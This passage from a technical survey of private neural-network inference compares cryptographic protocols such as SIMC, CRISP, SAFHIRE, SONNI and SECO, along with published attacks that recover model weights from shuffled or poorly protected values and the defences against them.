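| SIMC 2.0 | Leaves only the comparison with zero in the circuit | 2.3–4.3 times faster than SIMC |

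These speed-ups come from different networks and machines, so multiplying them would not give a reliable overall speed-up. All three systems protect only the weights. *SIMC 2.0* states that both sides know the architecture.

### A conditional weakness in SIMC

Fang and colleagues found that SIMC may not be safe with every kind of garbled circuit. A developer might want to add one of the many techniques for making garbled circuits smaller or reusable, but some would stop the protocol from working. Reusable circuits could be worse, because over several queries a client might learn the inputs and outputs of the activations, which the masks are meant to hide.

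The client would then know both the inputs and the outputs of a linear layer, which would make the weights easy to find. Fang and colleagues tried this on the fully connected layer of a seven-layer network and recovered the weights and biases with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

This problem affects a possible modification of SIMC, not the protocol that Chandran and colleagues proved secure. Fang and colleagues describe it as a potential issue that arises with specific optimizations. They have an interest in the finding because their own system competes with SIMC and does not use garbled circuits. Their warning is still fair, because a security proof covers a protocol only as written, and developers often change protocols to make them faster.

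### Function secret sharing

CRISP replaces garbled circuits with function secret sharing, which splits a function into two keys, neither of which reveals the function on its own. Each party applies its key to the same public number, and the two results are shares of the function's value at that number.

To compute ReLU on a hidden 31, the parties first add a random mask that neither of them knows, say 40, and both see the sum, 71. Each party then applies its key for the function "subtract 40, then apply ReLU" to 71, and their two results add up to 31. A second pair of keys, for the same function multiplied by the server's secret key, can produce the tag. These keys also take 71 as input, so the tag needs no further messages. Each activation takes one round and 2n bits of communication for n-bit values. For 32-bit values that is 8 bytes, while SIMC needs over 4,000 bytes.

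For linear layers, CRISP makes use of the fact that CKKS can encrypt complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It stores the value in the real part and the tag in the imaginary part. If the value is 4 and the key is 17, the tag is 68, and multiplying by a weight of 3 gives

3 × (4 + 68i) = 12 + 204i

Since 17 × 12 = 204, the tag is still correct, and the server needed only one multiplication. In Fang and colleagues' tests, this made fully connected layers 25% to 67% faster than in SIMC.

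They compared the two systems on a two-layer network for handwritten digits and a seven-layer network for small color pictures:

| | Digits, SIMC | Digits, CRISP | Pictures, SIMC | Pictures, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent in preparation (MB) | 266 | 5 | 4,063 | 78 |
| Time for preparation (seconds) | 4.26 | 1.45 | 32.81 | 16.37 |
| Data sent per answer (MB) | 174 | 49 | 2,244 | 136 |
| Time per answer (seconds) | 8.26 | 4.66 | 34.51 | 22.44 |

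Accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on both networks.

Some of this advantage may depend on how the parties get their keys. Someone has to create the function keys and masks without either party learning the other's part. Fang and colleagues suggest using a semi-trusted dealer, a trusted third party or a general MPC protocol with malicious security. The first two add a party that Muse and SIMC do not need, and the third would add to the preparation. Fang and colleagues do not say which option they assumed for their preparation figures, but 78 megabytes seems low for the third.

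CRISP's security also calls for caution, for two reasons. Fang and colleagues ran all the cryptographic computations with 32-bit integers, so their timings seem to leave out the extra bits that make the tags hard to forge. They also dropped one of the two checks in the protocol they built on. That check prevents a client from learning something from whether the server stops. They argue that it matters only when all the values in a layer are zero, which is very unlikely in a neural network. This argument is plausible, but it is about typical networks and is not a proof.

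### Malicious security for transformers

Muse, SIMC and CRISP all ran on image classifiers. According to *Comet* (2025), a paper on private inference for language models, making the protocol stop when a client cheats slows inference considerably, and malicious security for large language models is a key task for future research.

Several systems have since taken up that task. *SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) uses function secret sharing to protect the server from a malicious client and the client from a malicious server. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) improves on SHARK with a new method of authenticating comparisons, with keys half the usual size. It runs versions of BERT and GPT, is 1.49 to 2.69 times faster than SHARK, and sends two-thirds less data for BERT-base.

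Other designs reduce the overhead of malicious security by adding a third party. *Don't Eject the Impostor* (Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues) extends the setting of Muse and SIMC to three parties, where it is known in advance which one may be malicious. Mosformer, a three-party system by Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025), withstands malicious behavior on full-sized BERT and GPT-2 models. After preparation, it is about as fast as leading semi-honest systems, including BumbleBee, and sometimes faster.

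*Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) describes a design for image classifiers that uses a helper who follows the protocol and does not collude with anyone. It justifies relying on this helper because protocols with full security against malicious parties are an order of magnitude slower than those with weaker guarantees. A provider using this design must find a helper that it and its clients both trust, and the provider's weights are at risk if the helper secretly works with a client.

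### Hidden states that no text produces

A malicious client can sometimes attack a language model in another way that authenticated shares do not prevent. When the client runs the public first layers itself, as in one version of the system by Rathee and colleagues, it enters their output into the MPC protocol. This output, called a hidden state, is a long list of numbers for each token.

A client is supposed to compute the hidden state from a text, but a malicious client can enter any numbers it likes, and the protocol will accept them as valid input. Rathee and colleagues warn that it might learn something about the private weights this way. Their paper describes no such attack, but the concern is reasonable because the client would choose the input to the first private layer directly, whereas in an ordinary language model service it can only choose words.

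A rough count shows how much freedom this adds. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, while choosing a hidden state made up of 3,200 16-bit numbers takes 51,200 bits, so almost no hidden states can correspond to a text. Rathee and colleagues state in a footnote that there are more combinations of tokens than hidden states, which looks like a mistake.

A malicious client could also alter the text during generation. The model generates one token at a time, and the client enters the hidden state for each new token to get the next one. The client could enter the state for a different token and so steer the text away from what the model would otherwise have generated.

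Rathee and colleagues propose a remedy for both problems. It has to run on top of a protocol that already withstands malicious parties:

1. The client proves in zero knowledge that its first hidden state comes from a real sequence of tokens of the right length.
2. With each token it generates, the protocol gives the client a commitment to that token. A commitment is like a sealed envelope: it hides the token, and nobody can change the contents later. The client also gets the random number that it needs to open the envelope.
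3. When the client enters the hidden state for that token, it proves that the state matches the token in the envelope.
4. If either proof fails, the protocol stops.

The server never sees the text, because the proofs reveal only that the client followed the rules. With these checks, the client can do no more than it could by entering ordinary text.

Rathee and colleagues give no measurements for this remedy. The proofs must cover everything the client computes in the public layers, which can be a large part of the model, so they could cancel much of the time saved by running those layers outside MPC.

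FHE has the same problem if the client runs part of the network, as in Gecko. Gecko's proof assumes that every submission comes from a real input.

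## Letting the client compute the activations: SAFHIRE and the attacks on shuffling

In client-aided inference, the server computes only the linear layers. The client decrypts the result of each one, applies the activation, encrypts the new values and sends them back. *Efficient Pruning for Machine Learning Under Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) uses the term more broadly, for any protocol in which the server asks the client for help, including Gazelle, where the client sees only masked values. Here the term covers only protocols that don't mask the pre-activations, so the server has to disguise them in some other way or accept the leak.

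### Why designers want the client's help

The design removes the two operations that make deep networks slow under FHE. The server doesn't need to replace ReLU with a polynomial, because the client computes max(0, y) exactly. It doesn't need bootstrapping either, because the client sends a fresh ciphertext for every layer, as in Gazelle.

*nGraph-HE2* (Boemer, Cammarota and colleagues, 2019) describes a framework from Intel that works this way. It ran MobileNetV2, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using encryption parameters that allow only three multiplications in sequence. Boemer and colleagues knew of no earlier network run on ImageNet under homomorphic encryption. The provider can also use a network exactly as it was trained, whereas two earlier systems cited in the paper had to retrain with polynomial activations and lost 2.5 and 2.7 percentage points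 of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Concrete-ML, an open-source library from the company Zama, has a hybrid mode that divides the work the same way. In all these systems, the client has to stay online throughout, because the server cannot start a layer until the client has returned the activations from the previous one.

### What bare pre-activations give away

The Gazelle example used a layer with two outputs:

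y₁ = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 5

y₂ = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1

For the input (4, 7), the Gazelle client decrypted 73 and 71, which told it nothing. A client that computes the activations itself decrypts 31 and −12. It also knows the input, so for the first output it can write

4w₁ + 7w₂ + b = 31

This has three unknowns, so two more queries with different inputs are usually enough to solve for them. The same three queries also give the weights of the second output.

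The client can do this while following the protocol, which gives it the input and output of every layer. In the Muse attack, a client had to tamper with its shares to influence the inner layers. Boemer and colleagues warned that the pre-activations can leak the model, and presented their approach as a placeholder.

Adding noise to the pre-activations is an obvious remedy. BAYHENN tried a version of this in 2019, using a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random quantities rather than fixed numbers. The client received intermediate results from a few noisy versions of the network and combined their predictions. BAYHENN argued that the noise protected the exact weights for the same reason that errors protect the key in the learning with errors problem.

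*Learning Model with Error* (Wong, Ma and colleagues, 2020) refuted this claim with a theoretical analysis and experiments. A semi-honest client could recover all the parameters of a one-layer BAYHENN network. For deeper networks, a malicious client, or one that made more queries, could recover a model "as good as" the noisy approximation that BAYHENN uses.

The comparison with learning with errors is misleading because that problem uses arithmetic modulo q, where sums wrap around and a small error makes the equations very hard to solve. In ordinary arithmetic, small random errors tend to average out over many equations, and statisticians routinely solve such systems.

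### How SAFHIRE shuffles

In SAFHIRE, the system in *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, the server sends the client each layer's pre-activations in a secret random order. Suppose they are (31, −12, 8, 5) and the server sends them as (8, 31, 5, −12). The client applies ReLU, gets (8, 31, 5, 0) and returns these values encrypted. The server then restores the original order, (31, 0, 8, 5), and computes the next layer. This works because the client applies ReLU to each number separately, so the order doesn't affect the results.

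The server derives the order from a secret seed and changes it for every layer and every request. It does not shuffle the last layer, because the client has to know which score belongs to which class.

SAFHIRE does not hide the architecture. During setup, the client learns the size of each layer, the activation functions and the factors by which it must scale down its results. The scaling is necessary because the network runs on small whole numbers. Using such small numbers can reduce accuracy even though the activations are exact. ResNet-34 classified 70.16% of ImageNet pictures correctly with 16-bit sums, but only 49.47% with 12-bit sums.

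The threat model allows the client to send any input it likes at every layer. SAFHIRE's designers argue that shuffling still protects the weights, because a layer with 512 outputs has 512! possible orders and nobody could guess the right one. They concede that some information gets through:

- In the first layer, the client knows the order of the inputs but not of the outputs. It could learn the weight matrix with its rows in an unknown order.
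- In later layers, the client knows neither order. They say it could learn only a histogram of the weights, meaning how often each value occurs.

Both concessions appear in an earlier version of the paper and in the version available in October 2026.

The first one reveals more than it seems to, because the order of a layer's outputs has no effect on what the network computes. Suppose two hidden values are 31 and 0, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 5. The result is 2 × 31 + 5 × 0 = 62. Swapping both the values and the weights gives 5 × 0 + 2 × 31, which is also 62. A copy of the network with reordered rows therefore works as well as the original if the next layer's weights are in the matching order. The huge number of possible orders makes the original order hard to find, but someone copying the network may not need it.

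A histogram reveals much less. It might show that 300 weights have the value 3, but not where any of them are.

### The differential privacy argument

SAFHIRE's designers also offer a formal argument, which uses differential privacy. This is a limit on how much the result of a random process can reveal about its input. A process M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two neighboring inputs D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

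Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, both inputs lead to any given result with nearly the same probability, so an observer can hardly tell which input produced it.

If each number in a list satisfies such a limit by itself, called local differential privacy, shuffling the list makes the limit stricter. SAFHIRE's theorem applies a known result of this kind. The ciphertext noise plays the part of the randomness in each number. If n outputs each satisfy the limit with ε₀, the shuffled list satisfies it with

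ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8√(e^ε₀ · ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n))

For example, the first layer of ResNet-20 has 16,384 outputs on CIFAR-10 images. With ε₀ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives an ε of about 0.17. Before shuffling, a result could be up to 2.7 times as likely with one input as with the other. Shuffling lowers that limit to about 1.19, apart from the small allowance for δ.

All of this depends on the outputs satisfying local differential privacy. In the earlier version, SAFHIRE's designers said they had verified this empirically, because the noise they measured in the first layer followed a bell curve. They took that layer as representative of the others.

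Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, prove that the condition cannot hold when decryption is exact. Suppose the outputs are whole numbers. The client can decrypt correctly only if the noise is smaller than 0.5, half the distance between neighboring numbers. An output of 31 then reaches the client as a value between 30.5 and 31.5, and an output of 32 as a value between 31.5 and 32.5. These ranges do not overlap, so the client can always tell the two outputs apart by rounding. For two inputs that lead to these outputs, the definition holds only if δ is at least 1, which permits any leak.

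They also object that the theorem addresses input privacy, which is about whether an observer can tell two inputs apart when the weights stay the same. The model's secrecy depends instead on whether a client can tell two sets of weights apart when the inputs stay the same.

The October 2026 version of the SAFHIRE paper is more cautious. It adds that the measurements do not rule out rare large errors, that the theorem does not prove that the outputs satisfy local differential privacy, and that a guarantee for the weights would need further analysis, including of repeated queries. It now describes two ways to run the system. In exact inference, every decryption is correct and the model's secrecy depends on shuffling alone. In noisy inference, the server adds enough noise to obtain the formal guarantee, and some decryptions are wrong.

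The two sides seem to agree that exact inference has no differential privacy guarantee. The new wording may be a response to Kim and Lee, but the October version does not cite their paper.

### Working weights from two shuffled language models

Chen and Fan had already expected shuffling to do little against SEEK. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked shuffling directly in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*. They studied MPC-style protocols for transformers rather than SAFHIRE. In these protocols, the client receives shuffled intermediate values and computes the non-linear functions in the clear.

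The attacker is a semi-honest client that can choose its prompts and sees the shuffled values at every layer, in a new order for each query. The attack works because shuffling changes the order of the values but not the values themselves. If two queries produce nearly the same values, the client can match them by size without knowing either order. The attack needs the two sets of values to differ slightly, and small random rounding errors in the protocol cause these differences.

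Li and colleagues tested the attack on Pythia-70m and GPT-2, two small language models. It matched more than 98% of the values correctly in nearly every test, and almost all the values at 18-bit precision, the default in one widely used framework. The attack then recovered the weight matrices with their rows and columns in an unknown order. In most cases the reported difference from the original weights was between 0.0001 and 0.01.

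The recovered matrices form a working model because the order of the values is consistent from one layer to the next. Li and colleagues measured its perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Version of the model | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Recovered | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Recovered, after fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

Before fine-tuning, the recovered models were clearly worse than the originals. Fine-tuning took at most six minutes and almost closed the gap, though some of that improvement may come from the extra training rather than from the accuracy of the stolen weights.

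The attack took 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. Li and colleagues estimated the cost at under a dollar per model, based on an ordinary commercial service's price per token and prompts that lead to one-word answers. A service running under MPC would probably have to charge more, but the number of queries grows only in proportion to the width of the model's largest layer, so price alone is unlikely to stop an attacker.

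Model size may be a better protection. The errors were larger for GPT-2 than for the smaller Pythia-70m, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered weights tend to become less accurate as models grow. They did not test a model as large as those companies sell today.

It is also uncertain how many published systems the attack affects. Li and colleagues list Centaur, a transformer system from 2025, among those that show shuffled values to the client, but Kim and Lee say that it keeps its intermediate values encrypted or secret-shared and reveals only the final output.

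### Sorted columns from a SAFHIRE-style network

Kim and Lee aimed their own attack at SAFHIRE's design. For each linear layer of a ResNet-20 network, they exactly recovered a summary that does not depend on the order of the outputs. Their abstract reports this, but it also says that they recovered all the linear layers with zero error, which is inaccurate because they did not recover the weight matrices.

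For each column of a weight matrix, they recovered a sorted list of its values with the biases added:

sᵢ = sort(Wᵢ + b)

Here Wᵢ is column i, which contains all the weights that multiply the i-th input, and b is the list of biases. The zero error means every number in these lists was exactly right.

The two-output layer above shows what is missing. Leaving out the biases, its weights are

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
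|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Output 2 | 2 | −3 |

The sorted columns are (2, 3) and (−3, 2). A layer whose first output has the weights 3 and −3, and whose second has 2 and 2, would give the same sorted columns. Yet for the input (1, 1), the original layer gives 5 and −1, while the other gives 0 and 4. The sorted columns don't determine what the network computes because they don't show which weights belong to the same output.

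The client therefore recovers less than the reordered matrix that the SAFHIRE paper concedes for the first layer. In later layers, it recovers more than the histogram the paper concedes, because the values are still grouped by column, although the client does not know which input each column belongs to. When a layer has biases, the client also cannot fully separate them from the weights.

The attack needs a client that can choose the input to each layer, which SAFHIRE's threat model allows. For each layer, it took one more query than the layer has inputs, for a total of 5,712 queries across 21 layers. Kim and Lee prove that no method can always succeed with fewer. The 21 layers are all convolutions, so the total seems to leave out the network's final fully connected layer.

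A new random order for every query does not stop the attack, because sorting gives the same list whatever order the values arrive in. But it can slow the attack if the order of a layer's inputs also changes each time, because the client then cannot choose which column it sees and must keep querying until it has seen every one. Kim and Lee calculate that this takes about 5,400 queries for the widest layer, compared with 577 when the order is fixed. Simulated attacks needed between 58% and 87% of the calculated number.

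The slower case seems closer to how SAFHIRE works. Each request has its own session and its own secret orders, and the server rejects messages from the wrong round. A client therefore appears to get only one query per layer before the orders change. If so, 5,712 would be too low for an attack on the real system, but the attack would still be easily feasible.

Kim and Lee also ran the experiment with Concrete, Zama's software for TFHE, whereas SAFHIRE's designers wrote their own implementation in Julia. They modeled the first convolution as a matrix with 16 outputs, one for each filter. But a convolution applies each filter at many positions in the picture, and in SAFHIRE's description, the server shuffles the values from all positions together, which might mix several columns into one list. An attack on SAFHIRE's own code would show how much difference that makes.

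Kim and Lee also recovered the lists exactly for 600 convolutional layers in eight larger image classifiers and for 37 layers of a vision transformer with 86 million weights. These tests simulated the noise without encrypting anything.

### How harmful unordered weights are

SAFHIRE's designers consider weights without their order harmless. In the October version, they still write that, to the best of their knowledge, existing reconstruction attacks cannot exploit values in an unknown order. Kim and Lee disagree and give three uses for the sorted lists.

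The lists can identify a model. Kim and Lee trained 20 copies of ResNet-20 that differed only in their random starting point. A short fingerprint computed from the first layer's lists distinguished all 190 pairs of networks.

They can also show which network a model was fine-tuned from. Kim and Lee fine-tuned five of the networks in three ways, from mildly to aggressively, and matched all 15 resulting models to the right parent. For ResNet-50, the fingerprint of a lightly fine-tuned network was about 800 times closer to its parent's than to that of a separately trained version.

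These results are convincing, but their importance depends on what the provider wants to hide. Comparing fingerprints requires the weights of a candidate model, so the method can show which open-source model a company started from but doesn't reveal an unknown model. A company might find it embarrassing or legally risky to have its starting model identified. It might also welcome a way to check whether a competitor's service runs a stolen copy of its own model.

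The third use is copying the model, for which the evidence is much weaker. An attacker can train a copy on the scores that a service returns, and Kim and Lee tested whether the leaked lists improve that copy. With 5,000 queries, adding the column norms, which measure how large the weights in each column are, raised the copy's accuracy from about 71.6% to 74.7%. Using the norms of an unrelated network instead raised it to 74.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing roughly what such a network looks like, not from the leaked weights, and Kim and Lee also describe it as largely structural.

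The attack by Li and colleagues gives reason to take the risk more seriously, because it produced working models from shuffled values. It also weakens the general claim that no attack can use values whose order is unknown. But it targeted a different kind of protocol, and nobody has published a working copy of a network taken from SAFHIRE. The leak that Kim and Lee demonstrated helps an attacker recognize a model but has so far been of little help in rebuilding one.

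### Whether noise can hide them

The October version suggests that a server can add noise if it needs a stronger guarantee, at some loss of accuracy. It does not say how much. Kim and Lee measured the loss by adding random noise after every convolution in ResNet-20. They expressed the noise as a multiple of the largest amount that still allows exact decryption:

| Noise multiple | Networks identified, out of 20 | Predictions unchanged by noise | Accuracy |
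|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63.7% | 59.0% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 10.6% | 10.1% |

At 100 times the limit, the noise hardly affected the network's accuracy, but the fingerprint still identified every network. At 1,000 times, identification was no better than guessing, but accuracy had fallen by 23 percentage points. ResNet-56, a deeper network, did worse, with accuracy falling to 48.9%. ResNet-50 became unusable between 30 and 70 times the limit, because the noise builds up over its 53 layers.

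A client can also reduce the noise by repeating a query and averaging the results. At 1,000 times the limit, five repetitions lowered the average error in the recovered values from 0.92 to 0.38. Doubling the noise roughly quadruples the number of queries the attack needs, but does not prevent it.

Kim and Lee conclude that this kind of defence has no workable setting. Their tests support this for the networks they used and for independent noise added to every layer. The SAFHIRE paper proposes, as future work, limiting the outputs to a narrower range before adding noise, which would let a smaller amount of noise hide more. Kim and Lee did not test this, or networks trained to tolerate noise, which might stay accurate at higher noise levels.

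The alternatives that Kim and Lee recommend lose some of the advantages of client-aided inference. The server can run the whole network under FHE, which brings back bootstrapping, or the parties can hide the pre-activations with MPC, as in Gazelle and Delphi, which requires sending more data. A provider could also require a zero-knowledge proof that each input is well formed, much as Muse uses authenticated shares to hold a client to its values. That would put SAFHIRE outside the scope of Kim and Lee's theorem, but it would not stop an attack like Li and colleagues', in which the client follows every step of the protocol.

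## Models run on a third party's servers

So far the server has belonged to the model's owner. Suppose instead that the company in the hospital example rents computers from a cloud service. Inference then involves three parties: the client with the scan, the provider with the weights, and the host, which does the computing and should learn neither the scan nor the weights.

Most FHE systems do not hide the model from a third party that runs it, because the server computes with unencrypted weights. Njungle and colleagues say their framework could be extended to encrypted weights. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) treats the weights as public, which suits an open model like Llama but not a secret one.

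### The cost of encrypting the weights

The provider can encrypt its weights before uploading them. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) calls this arrangement common and says that, for its own method, whether the weights are encrypted affects only speed. That effect can be large, though.

Multiplying a ciphertext (c₀, c₁) by an unencrypted weight w gives another pair, (wc₀, wc₁). Multiplying it by an encrypted weight (d₀, d₁) gives three parts:

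(c₀d₀, c₀d₁ + c₁d₀, c₁d₁)

The host then has to relinearize the result to get back to two. Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues (2022), in *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference*, timed each operation in SEAL. Their unit is one multiplication by an unencrypted number at the smallest polynomial size:

| Operation | 4,096 coefficients | 8,192 coefficients | 16,384 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
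| Multiply by an unencrypted number | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Multiply by an encrypted number | 2.7 | 12.3 | 60 |
| Relinearize | 16.1 | 80 | 477 |
| Rescale | 7.6 | 38.5 | 175.7 |

With relinearization, an encrypted weight makes a multiplication about 19 times slower at the smallest size and 34 times slower at the largest. The gap narrows if the host also rescales after each multiplication, because it has to rescale whether or not the weight is encrypted. On two fully connected layers, encrypting all the weights made the multiplications 20 and 36 times slower without rescaling, but 3.1 and 4.1 times slower with it.

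These figures leave out rotations and activations, so they do not measure the slowdown for a whole network. Encrypted weights also make the noise grow faster. Rizomiliotis and colleagues assume a mixed protocol like Gazelle, in which every activation refreshes the ciphertext. Under pure FHE, the extra noise could require more bootstrapping.

### Encrypting only some of the weights

To reduce this overhead, Rizomiliotis and colleagues propose partially oblivious inference, which encrypts some of the weights and lets the host see the rest. They measure the harm by how accurate a copy of the model the host could build from what it sees.

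The host has to fill in the missing weights, for example with zeros. They tested this on a network for handwritten digits, which was about 99% accurate, and one for small color pictures, which was about 80% accurate. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The provider encrypted either a random selection of weights or the largest ones, and the host's copies had these accuracies:

| Weights encrypted | Digits, random | Digits, largest | Pictures, random | Pictures, largest |
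|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.1% | 85.2% | 43.3% | 32.2% |
| 20% | 95.4% | 87.7% | 28.2% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 81.8% | 43.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Rizomiliotis and colleagues conclude that the provider of the picture network can reveal 80% of the weights "with practically no security impact" and make the multiplications four times faster. Both claims seem too strong. With 80% of the weights revealed, the host's copy is 8 to 18 percentage points better than guessing, and a copy of the digit network is nearly as good as the original if the provider picks the revealed weights at random. The speed-up is closer to twofold if the host rescales.

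A bigger problem is that the tests assume the host has too little data to train or fine-tune its copy. Li and colleagues needed only a few minutes of fine-tuning to repair the language models they recovered from shuffled values. A host with 80% of the correct weights and enough suitable pictures could probably improve its copy the same way.

### Whose key encrypts the weights

Even if the provider encrypts every weight, someone has to hold the decryption key. If the weights and the client's scan are encrypted under the client's key, the host can give the client the encrypted weights to decrypt. If they are encrypted under the provider's key, the provider can read the scan once the host passes it on.

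Multikey encryption avoids this by letting each party use its own key. Chen, Dai and colleagues applied it to this three-party setting in *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts* (2019). Their system took about 1.8 seconds to classify a handwritten digit with a network of one convolutional and two fully connected layers.

The earlier toy encryption scheme shows how two keys work together. The client's key is still 7, and the provider's is 11. To encrypt the bit 1 under both keys, with random numbers 23 and 5 and an error of 2, the calculation is

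23 × 7 + 5 × 11 + 50 + 2 = 268

which is 68 modulo 100, so the ciphertext is (23, 5, 68). The provider subtracts 5 × 11 from 68 and gets 13. This partial decryption leaves (23, 13), the same ciphertext as in the earlier example, which the client can decrypt with its own key. In a real system the provider also needs to add flooding noise at this step, as explained earlier.

### The Silver Platter attack

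If the host breaks the protocol and the client cooperates with it, they can get the provider to decrypt the weights, which neither can read alone. Sperling and Kulkarni (2025) call this the Silver Platter attack in *SONNI*.

The attack works because the provider helps decrypt a ciphertext whose contents it cannot see. A dishonest host can return encrypted weights instead of the answer without the provider noticing anything unusual, and the provider's partial decryption then lets the client read the exact weights. If the weights fill several ciphertexts, the client can repeat the attack until it has them all.

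Sperling and Kulkarni derive the attack from the protocol and do not report running it against a real service. Their argument is still convincing because the protocol never checks what the host returns. The attack does not contradict the security of Chen and colleagues' design against a host that follows the protocol.

The provider cannot solve the problem by looking at the result first, because the result is private too. In some applications, such as face recognition, someone could reconstruct the client's data from the result.

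### SONNI's hidden checks

Sperling and Kulkarni propose a protocol, SONNI, in which the provider hides test questions among the client's data:

1. The client encrypts its data and leaves some slots empty. The provider fills these with secret test values and shuffles the slots.
2. The host computes the model's function on the client's data and a random function of the same form on the test values. It cannot tell which slots are which.
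3. The provider multiplies every slot of the result by a secret random number and partially decrypts it. The client finishes the decryption, which gives it only masked values.
4. The client sends the provider a hash, a short fingerprint, of the masked test results. The provider compares it with the hash it expects.
5. If they match, the provider reveals the random numbers and the client can read its answer. Otherwise, the provider stops.

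For example, if the test value is 3 and the random function is 2y + 1, the slot should hold 7. After multiplication by a mask of 0.5, the client should see 3.5. CKKS might give 3.4998, so both sides round before computing the hash.

A host that replaces part of the result with weights risks overwriting a test. If d slots hold the client's data and m hold tests, the chance of stealing k weights without failing a check is at most

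(d / (d + m))ᵏ

plus the negligible chance of breaking the encryption or the hash. Sperling and Kulkarni apply this to a model with 32,768 weights and ciphertexts with 1,024 slots. With only two test slots, the chance of stealing the whole model is 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸. The tests take up 0.2% of the slots.

The protection is much weaker for small thefts. With two test slots, the formula gives a 53% chance of stealing 328 weights, which is 1% of this model. Sperling and Kulkarni conclude that the chance of stealing even 1% of a model's weights is very small, which is true for models with billions of weights. A provider that cares about a few weights can reduce the risk by using more tests. With 512 test slots, the chance of stealing even ten weights is below 0.1%, but the tests take up half the ciphertext.

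The full overhead is also more than 0.2%, because shuffling and masking add multiplications, which use up levels. Sperling and Kulkarni give no running times, and their example is a single matrix rather than a deep network. SONNI does not yet support functions that rotate ciphertexts, which rules out the usual methods for linear layers.

When a check fails, the provider learns that someone cheated but not who, so a dishonest client could get an honest host blamed. Still, a host that wants to keep the provider's business has good reason not to risk failing a check.

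### Weights split among several hosts

With MPC, the provider can split each weight into secret shares and give them to different hosts. The client splits its input in the same way. The hosts run the protocol among themselves and send shares of the answer to the client. *FuseFSS* (2026) runs transformers on two servers this way.

When the provider and its clients split the model and the inputs into ordinary secret shares between two hosts, each host sees only random numbers. If the hosts combine their shares, they get the whole model and every client's input. Neither the provider nor the clients would notice, and the hosts could combine the shares years later if they had kept them. The provider therefore has to choose hosts that are unlikely to collude, such as competing companies.

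Using more hosts can make collusion harder. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on Shamir secret sharing, which hides a number in a polynomial. Suppose a model weight is 31 and the arithmetic is modulo 101. The provider picks a random slope, say 20, and gives three hosts the values of the line 31 + 20x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 51, 71 and 91. Any two hosts can combine their values to find the line and its value at x = 0, which is the weight. One host alone learns nothing about the weight, because a line through its point could have any value at x = 0.

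In general, there are 2d + 1 hosts, and any d + 1 of them can recover the weights. Zhang and colleagues reduce communication by packing k numbers into one polynomial. Their protocol sent up to 6.8 times less data than an earlier protocol for many hosts and was up to 1.75 times faster.

Packing k numbers together also lowers the number of colluding hosts that the system can withstand, to d − k + 1. In a system with 63 hosts, d is 31, so without packing, up to 31 hosts could collude without learning anything. Packing eight numbers together reduces this to 24. Zhang and colleagues also assume that all hosts follow the protocol and that neither the client nor the provider colludes with them, so their guarantee does not cover the collusion that SONNI addresses.

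### How SECO hides later layers from the client

In *SECO*, the provider runs the gateway server, which uses Delphi's protocol to process the first layers with the client. Two external hosts hold shares of the weights of the remaining linear layers.

Suppose one of those weights is 3, split into 82 and 21 modulo 100. The layer's input is 7, and a random mask of 20 hides it, so both hosts see 87. They also pick random numbers of their own, 15 and 40. The three servers then hold these shares of the result:

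| Server | Calculation | Share modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 3 × 20 − 15 − 40 | 5 |
| First host | 82 × 87 + 15 | 49 |
| Second host | 21 × 87 + 40 | 67 |

The shares add up to 121, or 21 modulo 100, which is 3 × 7. The servers prepare the gateway's share in advance under an encryption that all three must help to decrypt, so the gateway never sees the 3. For the activation, one host prepares a garbled circuit and the other evaluates it.

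The client takes no part in these later layers, so it does not learn their shapes or number. In one test, the gateway held only two of a ResNet-32 network's 62 layers, so the other 60 were hidden from the client. Preparing those 60 layers took the servers 290 seconds and 21.6 gigabytes of communication. According to the paper, this setup runs only once for each client. But it includes masks and garbled circuits, which normally work for only one query, so the servers would probably have to repeat most of it for each query.

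The two hosts learn the shapes of the layers they run, so SECO reveals most of the architecture to these outside companies while hiding it from clients.

SECO's security proof covers collusion between any two servers, as long as all parties follow the protocol and the client does not collude with them. The client's input stays protected because the third server's randomness still masks it. The provider is less protected, because if the two external hosts collude, they can add their shares and recover all the weights in the later layers. In the ResNet-32 test, those layers contain nearly the whole model.

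### Whom the provider has to trust

Each arrangement protects the weights only under certain conditions:

| Arrangement | What the provider relies on | What it can lose otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights encrypted under the client's key | The host never gives them to the client | All the weights |
| Multikey encryption | The host returns only real answers | All the weights, without noticing |
| SONNI | Its own checks on every answer | A few weights before a check fails |
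| Shares among many hosts | Few enough hosts collude, and none with the client | All the weights, without noticing |
| SECO | The two external hosts do not collude, and no server colludes with the client | The weights of the later layers |

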